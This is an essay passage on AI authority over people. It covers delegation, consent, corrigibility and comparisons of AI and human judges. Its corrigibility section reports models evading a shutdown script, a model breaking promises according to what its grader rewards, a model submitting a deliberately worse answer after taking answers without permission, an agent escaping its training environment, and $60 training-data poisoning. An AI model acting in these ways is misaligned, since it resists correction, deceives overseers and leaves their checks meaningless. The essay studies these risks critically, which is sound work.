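Authority can come from the governed in the sense that they control the terms on which others decide. Legislatures let central banks decide monetary policy because politicians are tempted to allow inflation for short-term popularity. The bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies, and politicians choose the next governor. Paul Tucker, whom Rost cites, considers such delegation legitimate only with a clear and limited mandate, transparency and explicit constraints. Viehoff's work suggests why this differs from epistocracy, in which people owe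 an expert obedience because she is an expert. A central bank governor may be chosen for her expertise, but the authority of her office has a different source.

An AI could hold power on similar terms. New Zealand's benefit system comes fairly close, since a later Parliament can repeal the arrangement. Its weakness is a broad mandate that lets the ministry automate far more without asking Parliament again.

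Constitutional courts are a harder case, because they can overrule the legislature that is supposed to control them. Citizens can still exert some control by amending the constitution. Judges also publish reasons that other lawyers criticize, and elected politicians have a say in who replaces judges when they retire or die. An AI judge would not retire, so a legislature would have to make its appointment expire to have the same say over its replacement.

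### Private consent

Two companies can agree to let an AI settle a dispute over a late delivery. Either could have refused, and the ruling binds nobody else. The AI seems to have some authority over the dispute because both companies agreed to let it decide.

Consent means less as people have fewer alternatives. A job applicant who ticks a box accepting automated screening has authorised very little if every employer in the trade uses the same program. Similarly, a warehouse worker whose claim is decided by a state's AI system can't take it to another state that uses human adjudicators.

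Companies that govern people without their consent sometimes try to make up for it with better procedures. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews the company's decisions about what people may post and publishes its reasoning, as a court does. Abiri thinks that the board can improve how Meta uses its power but not justify Meta having it. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that even with fair procedures, a corporation's authority doesn't come from the consent of the governed. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar argues that people can't be collectively self-determining if those who exercise power over them lack the authority to do so.

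### A vote to hand over power

Suppose a country votes by 70% to 30% to let an AI write its budget, after a fair campaign in which neither the AI nor its owner controlled what voters read. Someone who believes that authority comes from the governed seems bound to accept the result. Refusing would suggest that they care about keeping humans in charge and not about consent.

People who hold this view should probably accept an AI's authority if parliament can revoke it, as they accept the authority of central banks. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that this power to revoke might exist in law but not in practice. It argues that legitimate authority is always conditional, and asks who would feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent. People do not always defer, as Flint's residents showed when they turned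 against the tool their city used to find pipes. Control of a national budget would be harder to take back, though, particularly after an AI had written the budget for twenty years.

A permanent transfer is different because it also binds people who had no vote. If citizens voted from 18 to 80, with equal numbers at every age, then after 31 years half the electorate would have been too young to vote on the transfer. After 62 years, everyone who voted on it would be dead, and the AI's authority would rest entirely on their decision.

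Every generation binds the next to some extent by leaving behind debts, treaties, dams, and constitutions designed to be hard to change. But people who inherit a debt can still decide together whether to repay it, renegotiate it or default. A permanent ruler would leave them no way to decide anything together against its will. The original voters were entitled to give up only their own say over the budget.

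This rules out a permanent grant of authority, however large the majority, but allows a temporary one. Rost's requirement that humans periodically renew the mandate would let each generation decide. The country would have a real choice about renewal only if it could manage without the AI, so it would have to keep training people to write budgets and keep the ability to switch the system off.

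## The view that AI may decide only while people can correct it

A mandate that expires every few years keeps people in control only if the AI stops making decisions when they don't renew it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from causing serious harm, doubt that anyone can yet guarantee that an advanced system would stop. Their argument would apply even to a machine that made better decisions than people do, and it doesn't rely on Weizenbaum's objection to machine judges.

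Nobody can yet confirm what an advanced AI system is aiming at, so a government that gives one authority may be empowering something that pursues the wrong goal. Mistakes can compound because later decisions build on earlier ones, and people may be unable to take back some of the powers they grant. On this view, people should therefore keep an AI's authority limited and revocable, and extend it only as the system earns their trust. The argument applies to systems that learn their aims in training and can plan and act by themselves, and much less to New Zealand's benefit software, which follows fixed rules.

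### What accepting correction involves

Corrigibility covers more than having an off switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015. A corrigible system:

- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
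- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds that any system a corrigible AI builds must obey shutdown commands too. This now matters in practice because AI companies use AI to build their next models, according to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute that the prime minister read to a parliamentary committee (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If each generation had a 95% chance of producing a corrigible successor, and nobody checked in between, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60%.

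A corrigible system can still do a lot of harm. *Core Safety Values* includes a proof that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. Michigan's MiDAS, for example, did harm even though it couldn't resist being switched off. So the view requires institutions where somebody notices the mistakes and is willing to act, as well as machines that can be corrected.

### Why capability makes correction harder

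Thorstad examines an argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence its own shutdown button. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, someone will press the button with probability *g*, and that by interfering it can lower this to *f*. In a simplified version, the agent expects to achieve *U*, by its own standard, if it keeps running, and *P* if it is shut down. Interfering then gains it, on average,

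(*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*).

A more capable AI system can have far more reason to prevent its own shutdown than a weaker one with the same harmless goal. Suppose an agent's only goal is to decide as many benefit claims as possible. It will decide 100 more if it keeps running and none if it stops, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the off button. A weak agent might be able to lower that chance to 49%, which gains it one claim on average. An agent that could mislead the staff or copy itself elsewhere might lower it to 1%, which gains it 49.

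Training can add to the problem. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goals. For example, a model that has learned to pursue clearing files quickly has a reason to avoid being trained to clear them correctly, because that training would make it slower.

Some models have behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiment Thorstad describes, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script and carried on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

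Thorstad thinks people have made too much of this resistance to shutdown. Only some maths problems were at stake, and most of the resistance that remained after the instruction came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad also objects to the theory, because an AI may have several goals, and concern for human welfare could outweigh its interest in staying on. An AI that wants to continue could also still stop when asked, just as Thorstad's dog drops food he finds on a walk when asked, even though he would rather eat it.

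These are good objections to the claim Thorstad is criticizing, that advanced AI will probably resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But a legislature considering whether to grant AI power permanently needs only the weaker claim that nobody can yet rule out resistance. A dog's owner also has years of experience with dogs, and can pull the object out of the dog's mouth if it disobeys.

Nobody could be sure of doing the same with a superintelligence. Rost finds it paradoxical that a system would accept constraints it could overcome. It might value accepting them, but then people would again have to confirm what it values. Engineers might be able to build constraints that no intelligence can evade, but nobody has demonstrated any that would hold for a superintelligence. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the system would conclude for itself that it governs better if people trust it, though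 that would be reassuring only while it needed their trust.

Researchers also disagree about whether making an AI corrigible worsens its performance. Thorstad argues that the proposed technical solutions reduce performance considerably. Hudson claims to have a method that makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance, and reports that it worked in simple grid games and, through prompts, in language models. Neither setting is much like running a benefits agency, so an agency can't assume that the safer system will perform just as well.

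### Whether anyone can tell what a model is aiming at

Developers train language models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks with an automated grader and making high-scoring behaviour more common. A model trained this way might learn to do the tasks well, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second outcome reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader gives high scores only to good work.

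To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

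They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well. A tester who saw the late version only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have called it trustworthy.

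The versions they tested had received no safety training, so the figures don't show how often released models behave like this. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would be enough to stop this behaviour, since trainers have nothing to penalise when a model correctly guesses what they want. They cite an earlier experiment in which training against bad behaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. In other work they cite, models that had learned to cheat on tests also behaved worse in situations unlike the ones they had trained on. They also describe a case reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

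Suppose an agency trains a model to decide unemployment claims and scores it by how often experienced adjudicators agree with it. If the model has learned to seek a high score, it may decide claims well for years while people check its work, then change when they stop. Giving it permanent authority would remove the checks that had made it look reliable. Revocable authority with continued checks is safer, even if the model's aims never become clear, because a model that seeks a high score has a reason to decide claims well while it expects someone to check.

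Tests do catch some problems. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One concerned staying within its authorised scope and the other concerned reporting the actions it had taken, and a department expects much the same of a new official.

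OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release is a mildly encouraging sign about the company. But the newer model was worse than the older one at things that matter for holding authority, which casts some doubt on the idea that models earn trust over time. An agency that trusts one version therefore has little reason to trust the next without testing it again, and authority granted to one version should not pass automatically to its upgrade.

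On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, it also proposed a stricter way to earn trust. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear power industries use. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as theirs.

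### Losing control by sensible steps

People can lose the ability to take authority back from an AI even if the AI never resists. Suppose an unemployment agency begins, like Nevada's, with a tool that drafts rulings. The drafts are good, so the agency lets the tool decide claims that nobody disputes. The backlog is still long, so the agency adds disputed claims for small amounts. Employers and claimants start using AI to write their statements, human referees find these tedious to read, and the agency automates the hearings too. Every step has passed a trial, but after fifteen years nobody on the staff has ever decided a claim.

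When this process happens across a whole society, it is called *gradual disempowerment*. People lose influence through many delegations, each of which made sense on its own. The worst such outcome that Sienicki and Sienicki consider is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. They note that this could happen without any disaster, and that people might remain prosperous throughout.

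They do not think delegation leads there by itself. People can keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the machine, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In the imaginary agency, the legislature still has the right to repeal the program, but it no longer has an alternative to the machine. Susienka fears that people who stop judging lose a moral capacity, but the agency has lost a more ordinary skill, how to question two people who disagree about why one of them left a job. It could hire new adjudicators to replace the machine, but only the machine could train them.

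An agency could prevent this by giving human adjudicators a random sample of claims, say 5%. Out of 10,000 claims they would decide 500, enough to keep a small team in practice and to give the agency human decisions to compare with the machine's. This costs money every year and appears to achieve nothing until the agency needs it, so it is easy to cut.

It is uncertain how likely the large-scale version is. Sienicki and Sienicki treat each step, from delegation to lost influence to permanent loss, as a claim that needs its own evidence, and there can't yet be direct evidence for the last step. They also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand and interrupt them. But there is no agreed way to measure either, and a widening gap wouldn't prove that control is already inadequate.

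Leaders given temporary power have sometimes returned it and sometimes kept it. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost attributes the arrangement's success to conditions that may not hold for an advanced AI. The dictator was not vastly more able than everyone else, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he had refused. Where such conditions weakened, emergency powers tended to expand and outlast the emergency, as they did in the twentieth century.

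### Who does the correcting

Corrigibility leaves open who gives the corrections, and an AI built to obey the people in charge of it will obey them even if they are bad people. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making responsiveness to human control an AI's only goal, and concedes that this would need careful governance to prevent misuse.

This is a particular problem in courts. A minister who wants a country's judges to favour the government has to persuade, threaten or replace them one at a time, and some will resign or talk to a newspaper. If one program decides every case, the minister only has to change its instructions, perhaps without anyone outside the ministry knowing. The company that supplies the program or a hacker could do the same. In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which uses the fraud model described earlier, suffered a cyberattack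 that the prime minister said appeared to have involved AI tools.

People value human judges partly because the government can't correct them, so an AI judge that it could fully correct would lack judicial independence. Correction and independence conflict less if officials can correct the system but can't dictate the result of a particular case. Rost notes that the rule of law requires general, public rules that apply only to the future, and that this limits the form an override can take. A ministry could then announce that, from next January, the program will treat unsafe working conditions as a good reason to resign, but it couldn't tell the program how to decide the warehouse worker's claim. It could also suspend the program, provided that human judges were ready to take over.

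Leaders of AI companies share the worry about concentrated power, although they are among the people who might hold it. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the possibility that a few people will hold power in the future. He and the company's chief scientist wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that AI systems must remain subject to human control and that power should not end up in a few hands. In August Altman told an interviewer that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else with no say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). An assurance from one of those companies can't remove this fear unless someone outside the company has the power to enforce it.

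### What OpenAI and the British government proposed

In early November Altman warned against handing decision-making power to advanced systems, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a proposal based on this warning, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the same subject.

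OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Their concern went beyond hidden aims, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Even if an AI were perfectly aligned, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." On this reasoning, proving that a system has good aims would not be enough to justify giving it power.

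Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a proposal for AI companies to agree on limits that loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The preferred common measure of progress is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the proposal does not specify where that limit lies, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity could help show when a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards, but not whether those safeguards work.

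OpenAI has a commercial interest in shared rules, since they would bind its competitors. It says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, because a company that is cautious alone may lose customers to one that isn't, and its caution would then protect nobody.

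Burnham said that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The AI Security Institute's letter gives him some support, saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for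 global action* (2026).

Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which is close to the view that authority comes from the governed. But his guardrails don't determine which decisions a machine may make about a person. A government could have perfect control over an AI and still use it to refuse benefits to anyone it disliked.

### What caution costs

Moor's example of cars that become more dangerous when passengers take over shows that a human veto can cause deaths. Keeping only the power to withdraw the whole system avoids that problem, but using that power can cause deaths too. Suppose an AI that decides which emergency patients to treat first saves 200 more lives a year than doctors do. Once every five years, on average, a false alarm leads the regulator to suspend it for three months. Each suspension results in 50 more deaths, which averages ten a year.

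Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the system has a hidden fault that would kill 1,000 people a year until somebody stopped it. Without the power to suspend the system, the expected loss is 20 lives a year, so the power is worth keeping if the regulator would spot the fault quickly. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is five lives a year, and the power would cause more deaths than it prevents. Nobody knows the true chance for an advanced system. This favours keeping the power for now, because a regulator can give it up later but may not be able to get it back. But deaths during a false alarm are also irreversible, so uncertainty doesn't justify every precaution.

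Overseers who are less able than the machine may also correct it when it was right. Experiments can test whether human reviewers improve decisions in practice, but the objection would have force even if they usually did, because as machines improve, a larger share of the disagreements will be the human's mistake. The best reply is that people can often check work they could not have done, as when a chess player plays through a winning combination they would not have found. Such checking works for clearly stated limits, such as which claims a program may decide, but it works poorly for judgements such as whether a prison sentence was too harsh.

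The main weakness of this view is that it sets no point at which caution should end. Its supporters speak of AI earning trust, but Højmark's results suggest that an AI can behave well for a long time and still have the wrong aims. If no record could ever be good enough, caution that is presented as temporary is in fact permanent. Burnham's principle is explicitly permanent. OpenAI's limits are supposed to loosen, but the company hasn't said what evidence would justify loosening them.

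One possible standard is to test the testers. Højmark and colleagues first tried their method on models whose aims they already knew. A regulator could do the same on a larger scale by having developers build models with hidden faults and checking whether independent testers find them. If they found all of 60 such faults, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the testers would miss fewer than one in twenty of that kind. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, so this result would justify extending a system's authority by one step and checking again, but not making the grant permanent.

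## Whether AI systems judge people better than people do

Researchers have compared machines with human judges mainly by giving language models cases that real judges had already decided in experiments, and by comparing risk scores with judges' bail decisions. The language models have done very well on some legal questions, while the bail results are mixed. In both areas, the results depend heavily on what counts as a correct decision.

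### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a senior officer, had supplied an army that committed crimes against civilians. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at those crimes. Some judges read a precedent that supported his conviction, and others read one that supported reversing it. The researchers also described the defendant in one of two ways, either as regretting the violence and later working for reconciliation or as ridiculing the tribunal. That difference should have had little or no bearing on the legal question.

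In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. They ran each of the case's four versions 25 times and compared the results with those of the judges and 91 law students. The approximate rates below are calculated from the differences they report.

| Share who upheld the conviction | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supported conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
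| Precedent supported reversal | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal. The second result may be chance, since there were only 31 judges. The precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, as it did the students', but the defendant's character had no significant effect on either. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who follows legal rules and ignores everything else. But it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal, and they suspect it tended to agree with the lower court.

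Three of the judges gave reasons that contradicted their own decision, but GPT-4o never did. The comparison is not quite even, because the judges were short of time, and GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, which it could not fit into its memory. If a summary left out something important, the final ruling would not have shown it.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's remorse and then dismissed it. When they asked it how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction, whichever version of the case it was given.

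### A car accident in Kansas

Few judges hear war crimes appeals, so Posner and Saran's second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had asked 61 federal judges which state's law should apply to a car accident. The accident had severely injured a passenger whose friend was driving, and a court had put her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap.

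The researchers told some of the judges to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which has a simple rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. They told the others to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies. The researchers took that to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. They placed the accident in one of the two states and the home in the other, and varied which party deserved more sympathy. Together with the choice of court, this made eight versions.

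The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 25 times on each version of the case, and it was correct all 200 times. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. Running GPT-5 200 times is more like questioning one person 200 times than questioning 200 judges, but it is a fair test of a program that a court would use for every case.

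Repeating the experiment with seven other models gave mixed results:

| Model | Legally correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1's score came from always choosing the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. GPT-4o, an earlier release, did far better, so a court that switched from it to the newer model could have ended up with worse decisions.

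### Why the authors do not call the AI the better judge

Posner and Saran doubt that the judges made as many mistakes as the 52% suggests. South Dakota's standard lists several things to consider, including where the injury happened. One judge who chose Kansas explained that the car had been rented there, the passenger had been treated there, and the shared home in Nebraska seemed trivial by comparison. That argument is reasonable, even though it counts as wrong under the researchers' answer key. Wyoming's rule, which takes one sentence to state, leaves no room for such an argument. Averaged over the four versions in each state, the judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45%. So GPT-5 still had a large lead, about 23 percentage points, where the right answer was clearest.

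The judges' departures from the law also had a pattern. The law required the Kansas cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that judges who had read about the passenger's terrible injuries thought it unjust to take away two-thirds of her award. Legal realists hold that judges often bend rules for moral or practical reasons, and some think the law needs this to develop and to keep the public's acceptance. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, including Kansas's in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part in the experiment.

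This is a good reason to be wary of a judge that applies every rule to the letter, but it doesn't justify everything the human judges did. A court that strikes down a cap says so publicly, and others can respond, but a judge who dislikes the cap and quietly applies the wrong state's law leaves the driver to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars without knowing why. In the war crimes experiment, no judge mentioned sympathy for the defendant, although it seems to have affected many of their votes.

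In a lecture in April 2026, Posner noted that the AI models had decided like law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also argued that models learn from the official story of judging, in which judges only apply the law, and that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

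The comparison with students is less damaging than it sounds. People don't want students as judges partly because students know little law and have little experience of life, and an experiment on one narrow question can't show that a model shares those faults. The judge's task also matters. Posner and Saran had Claude, Anthropic's model, summarize their first study, and it suggested that AI might be valuable where rules should be applied strictly. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they inserted a remark that they doubt there are many such cases. That may be true of appeal courts, but benefit offices handle huge numbers of them, for example when deciding whether a claimant earned enough to qualify.

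### Consistency, bias and manipulation

In other tests, language models were much less consistent than GPT-5 was in the accident case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whose work Posner and Saran describe, asked models to pick the winner of invented legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the queries, even on a setting meant to remove randomness. Carissa Chen, then a fellow at Harvard, put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School, the answers changed over time and when she added an irrelevant remark such as "Red is the best color in the world". *Not ready for the bench* (2025) also reports that models' legal interpretations are unstable and differ from people's.

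These tests used models that are now old, and GPT-5 did not change its rulings when Posner and Saran altered their instructions. The questions also differed, because the researchers had built an answer into the accident case, whereas a question about the meaning of a disputed word may not have one. A model could be consistent on questions that have an answer and inconsistent on those that don't, which are the ones litigants most need a judge to decide.

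A model that gives perfectly consistent answers may still be measuring the wrong thing. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) compares this to trying to measure the temperature of the sun by carefully surveying a huge number of people who eat breakfast cereal.

Posner and Saran's tests for sympathy also reveal little about racial bias. Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge the speaker. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. Yet when asked directly about Black people, the more recent models gave mostly positive descriptions. An agency that tested for bias by changing the race stated on a form would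 have missed this. The same bias could affect any claimants who describe their cases in their own words, as the warehouse worker did. Human officials also have prejudices about dialect, so the agency would need to test both them and the models.

Models can also be manipulated in some ways that don't work on people. Chen cites research at Google suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. If a court uses a commercial model, a party with access to the same model can use a cheaper method, which is to try a thousand versions of its argument and file the one that wins most often. Lawyers study human judges too, but they can't test their arguments on them beforehand.

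### Pruss and Allen's objection

In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, consulted ChatGPT about whether "landscaping" includes installing a ground-level trampoline, the issue in an insurance dispute. He thought models might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words because the models learn from ordinary people's writing. He did not propose letting a model decide the case. Others have gone further and suggested that models could make legal interpretation more objective.

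In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) reject having judges use language models to interpret the law, for three reasons. First, someone must still word the question and decide which context matters. If every judge used the same model and prompt, rulings might become more consistent, but developers would be making the subjective choices where litigants can't see them. Second, the law asks what a *reasonable* reader would understand, and what is reasonable is partly a question of values. Engel and McAdams showed that GPT could reproduce the results of a survey about which objects count as vehicles, but Pruss and Allen reply that the two had adjusted the prompt until it recreated answers they already had. Third, even a perfect poll of the public would not entitle a judge to adopt its result, because the judge's duty is to decide the case. A judge who hands over that decision fails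 in this duty, just as they would by flipping a coin.

The first reason is weaker when the alternative is a human judge, who also chooses the context and may not reveal how. A court using a model can publish the prompt so that lawyers can challenge it. The second reason matters most for the experiments, because it applies to phrases such as "most significant relationship" as well as to words such as "vehicle". GPT-5's score of 100% on the South Dakota cases means that it always agreed with two researchers' reading of a phrase that reasonable judges interpret differently. The third reason is about authority, and would hold however accurate the model was.

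Pruss and Allen would let judges treat a model's answer as flawed evidence, like a dictionary definition. But they say a model must never decide, for example, whether a parent who pushed a stroller into a park broke the park's rule against vehicles.

### Bail and the people nobody released

Predictions seem easier to check than verdicts. In the United States, for example, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home to await trial. If the defendant misses a court date or commits a crime, there is usually a record.

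The best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), estimated that a program could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 and a form of machine learning older than language models.

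Such estimates face what researchers call the *selective labels problem*. If a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, the records show how those 700 behaved, but not how the other 300 would have behaved if released. A program that would release some of the 300 may be correcting the judge's mistakes or making its own. Suppose the judge jailed a man with a harmless-looking file because he threatened a witness in the courtroom. The program has learned from released defendants with similar files, most of whom caused no trouble, so it will rate him as safe, and because he was jailed, nobody can check whether that rating is right.

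Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and have the program jail the ten it rates most dangerous. They then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They know what happened to everyone in both groups because a judge released them all. The program's choices led to less crime than the strict judges' choices. However, researchers can't use this method to test the release of people whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

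### A randomised trial of a risk score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives firmer evidence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed it in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024). The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple formula that scores defendants on their age, criminal record and similar facts. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw the score and its recommendation before deciding whether to require cash bail. In the rest, the judge decided without them.

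Random assignment solves part of the selective labels problem. In two randomly assigned groups of 1,000 cases each, about the same number of people would behave well if released without bail. The groups can be compared without knowing that number. If judges working alone released 600 people without bail who then behaved well, and judges with the score released 620, then using the score spared about 20 people from unnecessary bail, whether the unknown total was 700 or 900.

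The score did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. The researchers also estimated how the formula would have done by itself. They could only calculate a range of possible results, because the formula would have released some people whom no judge released. The formula alone did worse than the judges, whether or not the judges saw its score, largely because it would have demanded bail from more people who didn't need it. A language model they tried in its place also did worse than the judges.

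This result is hard to reconcile with the New York estimates, but the two studies tested different kinds of tools. The Wisconsin formula was a short checklist, whereas the New York program based its predictions on patterns it found in hundreds of thousands of cases. The Wisconsin trial also covered only one county, whose judges may be unusually good. Still, it shows that an agency can't assume a statistical tool will outperform its officials just because another tool outperformed officials elsewhere.

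### The COMPAS dispute

A tool can be accurate overall and still treat groups differently. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica, examined COMPAS, the risk score at issue in the Loomis case, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime in the two years after being scored, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was fair because Black and white defendants with a high rating reoffended at about the same rate.

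Both were right about the figures, and no score could have satisfied both. To see why, take a score that labels people high or low risk. Let *p* be the group's *base rate*, the share of its members who reoffend. Let *V* be the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses by labelling them low risk. Then *F*, the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score labels high risk, is

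*F* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*) / *V*] × (1 − *M*).

Chouldechova (2017) published this formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. If two groups have the same *V* and *M* but different *p*, their *F* must also differ.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. Half of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. The score is perfectly calibrated: in both groups, 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels low risk.

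| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 750 | 250 |
| of whom reoffend | 450 | 150 |
| Labelled low risk | 250 | 750 |
| of whom reoffend | 50 | 150 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk (*F*) | 300 of 500 = 60% | 100 of 700 = 14% |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk (*M*) | 50 of 500 = 10% | 150 of 300 = 50% |

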